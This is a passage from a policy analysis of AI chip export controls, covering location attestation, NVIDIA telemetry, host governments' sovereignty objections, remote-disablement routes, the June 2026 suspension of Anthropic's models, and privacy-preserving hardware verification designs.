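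How far this applies depends on the design. The group was objecting to a bill that might have led to new hardware in every chip, whereas the June 2026 text would also accept software, audits or company statements. A server that only times signed replies gives an attacker little to exploit. Fleet Intelligence poses more risk. Its agent is designed so that it cannot change a machine's settings, but administrators install it with full privileges on every host, and a compromised update could remove that limit. NVIDIA's database of machines, locations and software versions would also be valuable to a thief. Other monitoring software carries similar risks, and operators already accept some of them, but they normally choose the supplier.

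The group argues that the mechanisms would raise costs by requiring extra components, power and processing, and that even slightly slower chips would matter at scale. That may be true of some hardware schemes, but it is a weak objection to the existing software. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the agent uses less than 1% of the host's processor and less than 500 megabytes of memory, which is negligible on an AI server. Paperwork, contract changes and lost customers are likely to cost operators much more.

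The group also doubts that location checks would work. It says that smugglers can easily spoof methods that rely on a device's own report or its place in the network, and that delay-based methods are complex and often unreliable. The spoofing objection applies directly to the compute-zone label, but has less force against signed and timed replies, provided that nobody has extracted the chip's key. Customers would lose even from a scheme that smugglers could evade, because honest operators would still send the telemetry.

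### How buyers have responded

The clearest reaction to the November requirement comes from Richard Rudometkin, vice president of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server seller with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the American rules meant "an entirely new layer of compliance" for honest customers who had already passed screening, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". But these complaints were about the remote-access rule and its licences. He said his company would certainly adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped to win approval for chips.

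Operators have also used the service voluntarily. In NVIDIA's May announcement, Lambda's chief scientific officer, Chuan Li, praised it for catching failures and early warning signs across the company's fleet. This is a testimonial published by the supplier, and Lambda is an American company that the new requirement does not cover. Still, it shows that an operator can want telemetry for its own reasons, and that having to send it to NVIDIA did not deter Lambda.

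The total of 100,000 enrolled GPUs is harder to interpret because NVIDIA has not said how many belong to volunteers and how many to Southeast Asian providers seeking partner status. NVIDIA also has not said how many chips it has sold, so the total cannot show what share of operators took up a free service. The enrolled GPUs would fill about 12 clusters of the size in the example.

Rudometkin and Li both speak for companies that sell computing equipment or capacity. Their willingness to use the tool is weak evidence that a laboratory renting the chips would accept it, because the laboratory gets less of the benefit and bears more of the risk to its secrets. Customers' concern about what telemetry can reveal is sound, but an operator's endorsement does not show whether they would pay more or change provider to avoid the exposure.

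The Center for Cybersecurity Policy cites an older case in which buyers did reject a product. In 1993 the National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls and data but gave the American government a way to decrypt them. A researcher at AT&T exposed a serious design flaw the following year, and only one commercial phone ever included the chip. Clipper could expose the content of people's conversations, so it is a poor comparison for a location check and a somewhat better one for detailed telemetry. Phone makers could also sell phones without it, while a neocloud that refuses NVIDIA's terms may have trouble getting comparable chips.

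## Why governments object to foreign observation of their data centres

Customers and operators mostly worry about their own business. A host state is also responsible for the machines that its army and police use, and it claims the right to decide which authorities operate on its territory. Some of its objections depend on what the reports reveal, so a design that reveals less would weaken them. Others would apply even if the reports revealed only that a chip was "not in a barred country".

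| Objection | Disclosure it concerns | If the recipient learns only "not in a barred country" |
|---|---|---|
| Reports reveal national computing capacity and how fast it grows | Chip identifiers and counts | Falls away, if nobody can count the answers |
| Reports show an enemy which sites to attack | Precise locations, or a registry of addresses | Falls away |
| Reports expose military, intelligence or police work on shared machines | Telemetry and customers' identities | Mostly falls away, but chips that cannot answer stand out |
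| A foreign authority enforces its law without the host's consent | Any report | Survives |
| Only one side observes the other | Any report | Survives |
| The exporter state can widen a narrow check later | Whatever it might add | Survives |

### What the reports could reveal

A country's computing capacity limits how large a model its companies and agencies can train, so rivals and trade negotiators would like to know it. Attestation reports would reveal that capacity if they came from most of the country's advanced chips and the recipient could count the chips. NVIDIA's market share makes this plausible. But the exporting state already has licence applications that list quantities. It would mainly learn from regular reports when the chips came into use and how many are still running.

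Large sites are also hard to hide. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts once the server and cooling are included, so anyone who learns the size of a power contract can estimate how many chips it could supply:

140,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts per chip = 100,000 chips

Satellites can photograph a data centre's building, cooling equipment and substation, but these images reveal much less about small clusters. A thousand chips need only about 1.4 megawatts, which an existing data centre might supply without any visible change. A defence ministry may care more about hiding a cluster of that size than a huge commercial one.

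If chips reported only that they were not in a barred country, that would remove most of the concern about revealing a data centre's capacity. But if each chip sends its own report, the recipient can count the reports even when they carry no identifiers. A single report for a whole shipment would hide how many chips are in use.

The best official record of the argument about vulnerable sites comes from a debate about weapons. In July 2009 India agreed to terms allowing American officials to verify defence equipment after delivery. Sitaram Yechury, an opposition member of India's upper house, attacked the deal in the Rajya Sabha's *Discussion on the Working of the Ministry of External Affairs* (2009). He said that letting Americans survey where India installed the equipment created "a new security threat", and pointed to the long American alliance with Pakistan. He presumably feared that a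 friendly observer might share what it learned with an enemy.

For data centres, this argument assumes that the enemy doesn't already know where the site is, but it probably does know where the largest ones are. Timed replies alone are too coarse to identify a building, but a registry of addresses would identify it, and a thief could copy the registry. If the recipient gets only a yes or no, it has no list of sites to share or lose. The verifier would still see the timings, so the host would have to trust whoever runs the landmark servers.

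Governments also rent commercial computing power. If someone receiving telemetry from a cluster knows that an interior ministry uses it, a sudden rise in utilisation could hint at a police operation, even if confidential computing hides the data. This objection applies only if the recipient has both the telemetry and a way to identify the customer, and a location check provides neither.

Chips used for sensitive work could still attract attention by failing to respond. TechNet, an American technology trade group, points out that many data centres have limited connectivity by design, and some are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. If a host moved 500 chips from a shipment to an intelligence agency's isolated network, those chips would stop responding while the others continued. Whoever receives the responses could then estimate how much computing power the host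 was keeping apart. CSIS notes that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so idle machines would partly obscure that estimate. On-site audits, which the Chip Security Act would also allow, would send inspectors into the building the host most wants to protect.

### Consent, reciprocity and later demands

Under international law, a state generally needs another state's consent to enforce its laws on that state's territory. Whether a timed check counts as enforcement is debatable, regardless of how much the operator's reply reveals. The exporting state can argue that no official crosses the border and that the operator chooses to reply under a contract with its supplier. The host can answer that an operator cannot consent on behalf of a government, and that an operator who might lose its chips has little choice.

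Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support on 3 December 2026 for adding a set of chip measures to the annual defence bill. If Congress adopts location checks through that bill, American legislators will have created duties for data centres in countries that had no vote on them, which makes those countries' objection easier to understand.

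One objection is that the reporting is one-sided, since American data centres would not report to Malaysia or Brazil in return. A host might not even receive the reports from data centres on its own territory. Advocates can fairly reply that export licences are one-sided by nature and that the host gets the chips in exchange. Sending the host a copy of each report would let it know as much about its own data centres as the United States does, though it would still learn nothing about American ones.

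Hosts fear that monitoring will widen later because they assume that the exporter state can change the terms after delivery, and that they will have less bargaining power once their companies depend on the chips. The original Chip Security Act gave them some reason to believe this. According to CSIS, it required location checks within 180 days and then a study of further mechanisms, such as throttling a chip's performance, which the government could mandate within two years. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), another American trade group, found a similar problem in the version before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. He warned in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that it raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which could mean reporting the tasks that chips perform.

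The bill's main requirement has narrowed over time, whereas NVIDIA made its optional monitoring service compulsory for foreign neoclouds. A host state therefore can't assume that every check will expand, but it has good reason to want a say if one does. Limiting what a check reports today to a yes or no doesn't give the host a say in later changes.

### Inspectors on foreign soil

The United States already checks its exports abroad, which is the obvious reply to the objection about consent. In an end-use check, an American official visits a foreign buyer before BIS approves a licence or after the goods arrive. BIS completed over 1,500 checks in 2023, its highest annual total, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

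The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how the bureau checks on goods shipped abroad. A specialist in the United States picks a risky shipment and notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer then works with the American embassy and the foreign government to schedule a visit, goes to the site and tries to account for the goods. The bureau rates the result favourable, unfavourable or unverified.

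An unverified result means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused access or was no longer at the address. Of 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS rated 94 (about 14%) unverified and 38 unfavourable. The figures do not show how many of the 94 went unfinished because a government objected.

End-use checks are a good precedent for foreign verification, but they depend heavily on the host government, which can delay or block a visit it knows about. A timed check can run without any contact with the local ministry.

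For years China used this power to frustrate American checks on computers and other technology, until the two countries reached an understanding in April 2004. By October, Under Secretary of Commerce Kenneth Juster reported that visits were following the agreed schedule without resistance. In his speech, excerpted in *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004), he said that only countries that allowed access could get more flexible licensing.

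China's consent to one kind of inspection did not settle whether it would accept another. In 2007 the United States began letting selected Chinese companies receive some controlled goods without individual licences if they accepted on-site reviews. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the US Commerce Department had no specific agreement with Beijing for those reviews and was relying on the 2004 understanding as a stopgap. GAO recommended suspending the programme in China until Commerce had a suitable agreement and review procedures. Commerce disagreed, saying the 2004 understanding covered all such inspections. According to the US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China*, the programme nearly collapsed at the end of 2008 and recovered after China's commerce ministry agreed to site visits in early 2009.

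Cooperation later broke down again, and by October 2022 China had not allowed a check for more than two years. BIS then announced that if it could not complete a check within 60 days, it could move the company from its Unverified List to the Entity List, which brings much tighter licensing. A legal alert on JD Supra explains that a company could now be put on the Entity List because its own government had blocked the visit. In the year after the announcement, BIS finished more than 130 checks in China. China seems to have allowed them much more because of this pressure than because it had changed its mind about foreign inspectors.

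In 2009, India negotiated terms for American verification of defence equipment that it bought from the US government. According to the Indian government's written answer in the Rajya Sabha, *American experts inspecting defence equipments* (2009), the United States would have to consult India, and the two would verify equipment at an "agreed date, place and time". The government denied that Washington had gained a unilateral right and presented access to advanced technology as the main advantage. India was then seeking 126 fighter jets under a contract that could exceed $10 billion, according to the Arms Control Association's *India, U.S. Agree on Defense Trade Monitoring*.

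A later Indian government kept the arrangement. In a written answer to the Lok Sabha, *End Use Monitoring Agreement* (2014), the foreign ministry said the terms did not compromise India's sovereignty because they provided for joint consultations and did not allow unilateral American action. Two governments led by rival parties therefore accepted foreign verification of weapons, which are at least as sensitive as most data centres, once they had a say in how it happened. The comparison is imperfect because the Indian government bought the weapons itself, whereas private companies buy most AI chips and their governments may have no part in the negotiation.

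In March 2026, Alper and Nellis of Reuters described a draft American rule under which foreign firms wanting up to 100,000 chips would need government-to-government assurances. Installations of up to 200,000 chips could also require visits from export-control officials. The draft would have given host governments a more direct role than a routine exchange between a chip and a server does, but 3DTested reported that the administration withdrew it that month.

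Hosts have the most control over physical inspections, but Jacob Feldgoise says in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks. Timed checks could still include some of what India obtained, such as a schedule that the two governments agree on in advance. Advance notice would do little to weaken the checks if they were frequent, because a smuggler would have to bring the chips back for each one.

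### The freedom to decline

A host state can also refuse to buy the chips. India's foreign ministry made this point in 2014 when it told parliament that the American terms did not limit India's "sovereign choice of whether, where and what we choose to buy". If a government knows the terms and lets the purchase go ahead, it has a weaker case for claiming later that it never consented.

The reply works best when the buyer has a comparable alternative and the terms stay fixed. NVIDIA's dominance makes it doubtful that buyers of advanced AI chips have such an alternative. Chinese suppliers offer one, but Transformer judged in 2025 that they were far behind in quality and scale. The terms can also change after purchase. For example, NVIDIA's November requirement may apply to machines that operators already own. A government could still forbid operators to comply, but much of the harm would fall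 on its own companies.

### Who speaks for host states

Much of the published case for host states' objections comes from American companies and analysts. TechNet, for example, argues that foreign governments could interpret location checks as "ongoing technical visibility" into systems inside their borders, even if nobody accessed user data. It predicts that they might respond by restricting American technology or requiring locally controlled alternatives, but it names no government that has made the complaint. TechNet also has its own reasons to oppose the bill, as does ITI, whose members sell chips and cloud services.

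Flynn's article appeared in an Indian trade magazine, but it does not present an Indian view. He writes that allies are increasingly worried about the security and privacy of American technology, but calls those worries "unfounded". His examples are countries that are replacing American software or banning some of it from government use. These examples show distrust of American suppliers, which might extend to chips, but not that any country has objected to a location check.

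CSIS relies on a similar comparison. It says that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter partly because of concerns about American control through the aircraft's software. Cost and a wish for strategic autonomy also played a part. The example supports CSIS's warning about foreign control better than it supports the claim that governments object to being observed.

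Official statements about AI chips themselves are rarer. China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in 2025 over alleged tracking and shutdown risks. European leaders have complained about dependence on American and Asian technology companies, and in June 2026 the EU launched a plan to strengthen its own chips, cloud and AI (ABC News, *European Union launches tech sovereignty initiative to boost chips, cloud and AI*, 2026). A government that objects to this dependence may not object to a chip reporting its region.

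Of the six objections, the one about consent has the strongest official support. China repeatedly refused consent, and India wrote a consent requirement into the terms of its purchases. By contrast, Yechury raised the objection about vulnerable sites in opposition to his own government, which accepted inspections anyway. Trade groups may still be right about what other governments think. A ministry that needs American licences has good reason not to criticise their terms in public, so its silence is poor evidence that it accepts them.

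## The separate fear of being switched off

A government could let a foreign agency know where its chips are and still refuse to let that agency stop them. Remote disablement lets an outside party stop or degrade a chip, or withhold a renewal that the chip needs to run. A chip that only signs replies to location checks exposes its owner to observation but not to disablement. If a chip needs a fresh code every month, its owner depends on whoever issues the codes, even if the chip reports almost nothing.

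Attestation and remote shutdown are easy to confuse because both can use the same network connection. Even a location check requires a server to send the chip a random number to sign. But if the chip's firmware can only sign that number and send it back, the server cannot use the exchange to stop the chip.

### Four routes to a cut-off

| Route | Special feature in the chip? | Effect on chips already installed | Would an air gap help? |
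|---|---|---|---|
| A command to the chip | Yes | They stop at once | Yes |
| A licence that expires | Yes, though a firmware update might add it | They stop or slow down when the licence runs out | No |
| Refusal of updates or spare parts | No | They keep running, but failures and security flaws accumulate | No |
| A legal order to the supplier | No | Depends on what the supplier still controls | Only against what the supplier controls over a network |

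A chip can obey a stop command only if its maker has built in something that recognises the command. Software on the host machine could do much the same without that feature, since a program with full administrator privileges can halt jobs or shut the machine down. The current Fleet Intelligence agent cannot do this, but a later version could.

An expiring licence needs no command. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has done that much work, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator gets another licence. Suppose each licence allowed an H100 to perform 10²¹ operations. At 40% utilisation it would last:

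10²¹ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

An operator that expected a refusal could stretch the same licence to about 117 days by cutting utilisation to 10%. It could also stockpile licences if the issuer allowed it. The size and number of licences therefore determine how much warning a host state would get.

Existing chips might be able to support such a scheme. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimates that a firmware update could deliver a minimal version within a year to chips with three fairly common security features. The chip must verify its firmware, so an operator cannot install a version without the licence check. It must block a return to older firmware. It also needs secure memory that keeps its data when the power is off, so nobody can use a licence twice. An attacker might still defeat the scheme,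 but this might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat across thousands of chips.

Licensing has an advantage over location checks because a smuggled chip would stop working even if the smuggler never connected it to a network. The same 2024 design paper suggests that chip makers might therefore be allowed to sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. Without licensing, those customers might not get chips at all.

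But a licence gives its issuer power over honest owners too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this power as the purpose of licensing, which it calls a "controllable pause button" that would let governments or international bodies halt large-scale AI development after the hardware is in place. The issuer could deliver licences digitally or on physical media, so disconnected chips would still need renewed licences. A host's objection would depend heavily on whether the issuer was Washington, NVIDIA or a body in which the host had a vote.

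Refusing support works much more slowly. If 5% of the chips in an 8,192-chip cluster failed each year and the operator could buy no replacements, about 7,000 would still work after three years. The lack of security updates might become a problem sooner.

Attestation also allows a milder form of refusal than switching chips off. If NVIDIA revoked a chip's certificate, the chip could still compute, but customers who insisted on valid attestation would reject it. An operator that specialised in confidential computing could lose much of its business this way.

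### Continuity against secrecy

The argument for treating disablement as the graver threat is that it can interrupt services. A hospital can keep using a scheduling system that reports its power use to NVIDIA, but it may lose that system if the chips stop. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe comparing AI to electricity and warning that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Even an unused power to disable chips can provide leverage, because a government that fears a cut-off may give way in an unrelated trade dispute.

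Disclosure is worse than a cut-off in that nobody can reverse it. An exporter can restore a service after two weeks but cannot make a rival forget the size of a training run. Observation can also stay secret for years, whereas everyone notices a cut-off and future buyers take it into account.

The fear of being watched has also been enough to drive buyers away. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, recalls being acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed American surveillance of internet traffic. Foreign customers looked for European providers and data centres even though no one had cut off their service, and Germany's chancellor called for a "European internet". Being switched off is probably the graver threat to hospitals, power grids and armed forces, but an AI laboratory with a valuable secret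 could reasonably fear being watched more.

### The model cut-off of June 2026

The clearest recent cut-off involved AI models and required no special chip. On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

Three days later the US government issued an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. It did not affect Anthropic's other models. The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

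Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. It did so because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

On 14 June, a European Commission spokesperson said that US export controls on Anthropic should not discriminate against partners and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The EU then had to negotiate for access with the White House rather than with Anthropic (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026).

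The British government reportedly asked for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one. The government was calmer in public. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords exchange on 16 June in which a minister noted that the models were unavailable in the United States too, and declined to discuss American export decisions.

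The French reaction was stronger. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the kill switch "no longer a hypothesis". The economy minister, Roland Lescure, told parliament that the order might backfire because American companies had lost the models too (Assemblée nationale, *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*). In a second reply, he accepted a deputy's comparison with de Gaulle's decision to build a French nuclear deterrent and cited €650 million of new public investment (Assemblée nationale, *Accès à Fable 5*).

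The US government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic coordinated their access with the government.

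Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that this was not a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. American officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users. When they decided to use compulsion, export control was the strongest power immediately available. It regulates access by foreigners and gave officials no obvious basis for banning Americans from using an American model at home. The restriction therefore probably singled out foreigners because of how the statute works, not because officials wanted to punish allies.

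That argument is persuasive about motive but less reassuring about dependence because, as Christakis accepts, one government's decision still took the models away from everybody at short notice. The practical harm was modest. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that other models could do most of the same work and that European public services did not yet rely heavily on American models.

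The order worked quickly because Anthropic's customers used the models as a hosted service, which the company could withdraw. A similar letter to NVIDIA could stop new sales, updates and repairs, but chips already in a Malaysian data centre would keep running. If those chips needed a monthly licence, the letter could stop them within weeks. A licensing feature would therefore give Washington the kind of legal control over chips already sold that it has over hosted services.

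Doubts about an order's legality might not help the host state in time. Export experts told Reuters that the June order was legally questionable because users reach a model remotely and nobody physically exports it. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it.

### Whether observation leads to a cut-off

Observing a system can provide grounds for disabling it. The June order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. A failed location check on an exported chip could likewise start an investigation that ends with the operator losing supplies, even if the failure had an innocent cause.

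Better information also makes it easier to target a cut-off. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have cut off only foreigners. This would have reduced the total harm, but it would also have removed the harm to Americans that Lescure expected to force a rethink. Similarly, a government that knew exactly which chips were in which country could disable one country's chips and spare its own companies abroad.

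On the other hand, observation can remove a suspicion. Before Washington lifted the June controls, Anthropic trained a new filter to block the reported technique, and government researchers tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers agreed that both sets of safeguards were extraordinarily strong. In the earlier dispute over export inspections in China, refusing observation made a cut-off more likely, because BIS threatened companies with tighter controls when it could not complete a check.

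This protection is unreliable, though. Anthropic had worked with the American and British governments to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but this did not prevent the order. It is unclear how much the later tests contributed to lifting it, because the company's chief executive had also met Trump at the G7 summit, and Trump's view of the company seemed to soften afterwards.

Observation is most likely to protect an operator if the rules specify in advance what happens after a failed check. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act allows time for repairs but does not guarantee an operator the chance to explain a failure before anyone withholds supplies.

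### NVIDIA's denial and the F-35

In August 2025, soon after China's internet regulator questioned it about alleged remote-shutdown risks, NVIDIA published a denial titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and argued that a built-in way to disable them would create a single point of failure for hackers to attack. It cited the Clipper chip as a warning and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

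The security argument is strong against a secret backdoor. It also has some force against an openly declared licensing scheme, because a failure at the licence issuer could stop honest users' chips, and a thief with the signing key could license smuggled ones. But the parking-brake comparison is about who should have control, which better security would not settle.

NVIDIA's statement distinguished hardwired controls from optional software that the user controls. The company has since made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. The Fleet Intelligence agent only reads data, so this is consistent with NVIDIA's denial that its chips have a kill switch. But an assurance that relies on software being optional can lapse when the supplier changes its terms, as this change shows. The denial also covers only what is in the chip, and NVIDIA cannot promise to disobey an American legal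 order.

The usual comparison is the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly. Nobody has publicly established that the United States can switch one off remotely, and the US office that runs the programme denied in March 2025 that the aircraft has a kill switch. The hesitation that CSIS describes in Spain, Portugal and Switzerland is evidence only of what buyers fear.

Dependence on American support is much better established. Foreign operators of the F-35 rely on the United States for software, spare parts and much of the mission data that helps the jet recognise enemy radars. An air force that lost this support could still fly, but its aircraft would become less useful as threats changed and parts wore out. In 2019 the United States also removed Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, and it never delivered the jets Turkey had ordered.

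The F-35 is therefore a good precedent for a supplier refusing support, but not for one sending a command to switch off a chip. Even for refused support, the comparison probably overstates the danger to a data centre. A GPU doesn't need updated intelligence about enemy radars, and it can keep training or running models on old software until the hardware fails, although new programs may eventually require newer drivers.

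### Which assurance answers which fear

| Assurance | Effect on observation | Effect on disablement |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer on region, with no chip identifier | Removes most of what the recipient learns | None |
| A chip that can report but accepts no stop command and needs no renewal | None | Closes the command and licence routes |
| Firmware updates that the operator can inspect and decline | Lets the operator reject added telemetry | Stops the maker from quietly adding a disabling feature |
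| Long licences, with the host sharing control of renewal | The issuer may learn how much the chips compute | Gives warning and makes a unilateral refusal harder |
| Spare parts in stock and a second supplier | None | Softens a refusal of support |
| A binding promise of supply, with notice and appeal | None | Limits legal orders, if the exporter state keeps it |

A report-only chip would directly address the fear of a remote command, and it would be enough for a location check. The host would have to verify that the chip has no other function. Attestation could help by showing that the chip is running the exact firmware that the host's engineers have examined, but ruling out a hidden circuit would be much harder.

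Control over updates is more awkward. If an export licence requires attestation against NVIDIA's latest approved firmware, an operator that declines an update will fail the check, so the reporting requirement would force it to accept whatever the update contained. To avoid this, the verifier would have to keep accepting older firmware, at least until someone found a serious flaw in it.

No chip design can protect a host against a legal order to its supplier. That protection requires a commitment from the exporter state, and Europe has already asked for one. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, considers those fears overblown but urges Washington to guarantee access to American AI technology. Roberto Viola, a senior EU official, made such guarantees his main request when he went to Washington to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains.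 The EU had already received informal assurances that joining would not oblige it to copy American chip export controls, but Viola obtained no assurances about future access to advanced chips and models.

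## The case that better design can satisfy both sides

To enforce an export licence, the United States needs to know whether a chip has gone to a barred country, but not the chip's serial number, its minute-by-minute utilisation or the tenant's name. If a chip could reveal only what the licence requires, much of the conflict between exporters and hosts might turn out to be about unnecessary disclosure. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) take this idea furthest in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They expect that governments will impose some form of oversight anyway if AI comes to be seen as dangerous on the scale of nuclear technology. Better hardware could make that oversight more private and less dependent on any one country.

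The proposed designs differ in what the recipient learns and in whom the host still has to trust.

### Answers that reveal less

IAPS distinguished locating a chip anywhere in the world from the narrower task of showing that it is not in a restricted country. It thought the narrower check was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, whereas general geolocation still had unresolved problems.

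A chip can reveal less about its location by waiting before it replies, as Petrie and colleagues point out. Suppose the nearest barred country is 1,000 km from the landmark server, so that any reply within 10 milliseconds shows the chip is outside barred territory. A reply after 1 millisecond would show that the chip was within 100 km of the server. If the chip delayed its reply to 9 milliseconds, the reply would show only that it was within 900 km, an area 81 times as large.

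The chip could also time the exchange itself. It would contact the landmark without identifying itself, work out whether it was in a permitted area and sign only that result. Nobody outside the chip would then have even a rough measurement. But the exporter state would have to rely on the chip's clock and firmware, and the host would have to trust the same firmware to send nothing else.

Even an attestation that says only "yes" needs a signature, which under present designs can identify the chip. A group signature would hide which chip replied. Each chip in the group has its own secret key, but the recipient checks all their signatures with the same public key, and so learns only that a genuine chip in the group replied. The specifications for the security chips in ordinary PCs have long included a related scheme, called direct anonymous attestation.

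Complete anonymity would defeat an export check, because a smuggler could sell 999 of 1,000 chips and have the remaining one answer 1,000 times. Each signature therefore needs a tag that stays the same for one chip for, say, a month and then changes unpredictably. The recipient would still learn how many chips were running, but it could not match the 1,000 chips it counted in March to the 1,000 it counted in April.

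The host would also have to trust whoever manages the group, since many such schemes let a manager identify the signer. An exporter state would probably want this power, because identifying the 999 chips that replied would show which one was missing.

Other designs would prove that a configuration meets a rule without revealing the configuration. For example, trusted code could check the chip's firmware against an approved list and sign a statement that the firmware passed, without giving a potential attacker the version number. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an operator could similarly prove that all the chips it bought for a data centre are networked together, which would show that none had gone elsewhere.

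They apply the same principle to training runs. Each processor would issue a signed receipt for the operations it performed, and the processors would add up the receipts and report only that the total was below some limit. The laboratory that trained a model on 8,192 rented chips used about 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, so its chips could certify a total below 10²⁵. If the model was trained on at least 20 tokens per parameter, it could have at most about 290 billion parameters under that limit. The same ceiling would apply to every run that passed, and the actual model could be far smaller.

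The laboratory would have to trust the code that handles the receipts. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would require less trust. However, Ansari cites researcher Yonadav Shavit's earlier judgement that such proofs are too inefficient for large training runs.

### Changing who checks

A host could run the verifier itself and pass on only the verdicts. The raw evidence would stay in the country, and the host would see reports that it does not receive under the current protocol. The exporter state would then have to trust the host not to approve smuggled chips. Washington might accept this from a close ally, but probably not from a government it suspects of tolerating diversion. The host would still depend on NVIDIA for reference data, as it would with any local verifier.

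A neutral verifier would avoid some of this. In a working paper from the American research institute RAND called *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect states to trust a third party's good faith more readily than a rival's. But a third party could take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services. They mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct its interviews.

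They also describe a jointly guarded computing cluster. The verifier would supply and secure the machines, while the inspected side would control the room and everything that left it. The verifier could then run tests on sensitive records but take away only the agreed result, much as information barriers in warhead inspections reduce a measurement to a pass or fail.

Open-source reporting software is closest to current practice, since NVIDIA already publishes the code for its Fleet Intelligence agent. Operators can inspect such code, but they still have to trust the recipient with the data and NVIDIA with the chip's firmware.

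For extra protection, Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected side physically limit a monitoring device to agreed kinds and amounts of data, possibly by keeping it off the internet. They also suggest keeping some details of a check secret because publishing all of them could help someone evade it, though a suspicious host would presumably want to know those details.

### A sealed processor beside the chip

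Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would combine many of these ideas in new hardware. David Dalrymple developed the original concept. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned a three-part study of it in 2025.

The AI chip and its memory would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the enclosure would pass through this processor. It could check a claim locally, sign the result and encrypt anything that left the enclosure. If someone broke in, sensors would wipe the secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to permanently disable the AI chip. The sensors would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

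The guarantee processor would be much easier to audit than the AI chip because it could be small and simple, and its makers could publish the design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests comparing the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to install three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, give them the same instructions and act on what at least two report, so that a function hidden by one manufacturer could not decide the result alone.

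Dalrymple originally envisioned an even more private device. It would enforce agreed rules by itself, so no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. The rules would also prevent any later update from making it report back.

Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that early versions could not achieve this. A chip cannot detect whether its user has malicious intent. Early devices would need occasional physical inspections, which require a register of owners and locations. It would also be very hard to define "backdoor" or "kill switch" precisely enough for permanent firmware to forbid them.

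### Who may set the rules

The owner could have sole control of a FlexHEG and use it only to prove claims that the owner chose. A government might punish an owner that refused to prove something, but the device would keep working. The owner could also bind itself to a rule for a fixed period and prove to others that it could not lift the rule early.

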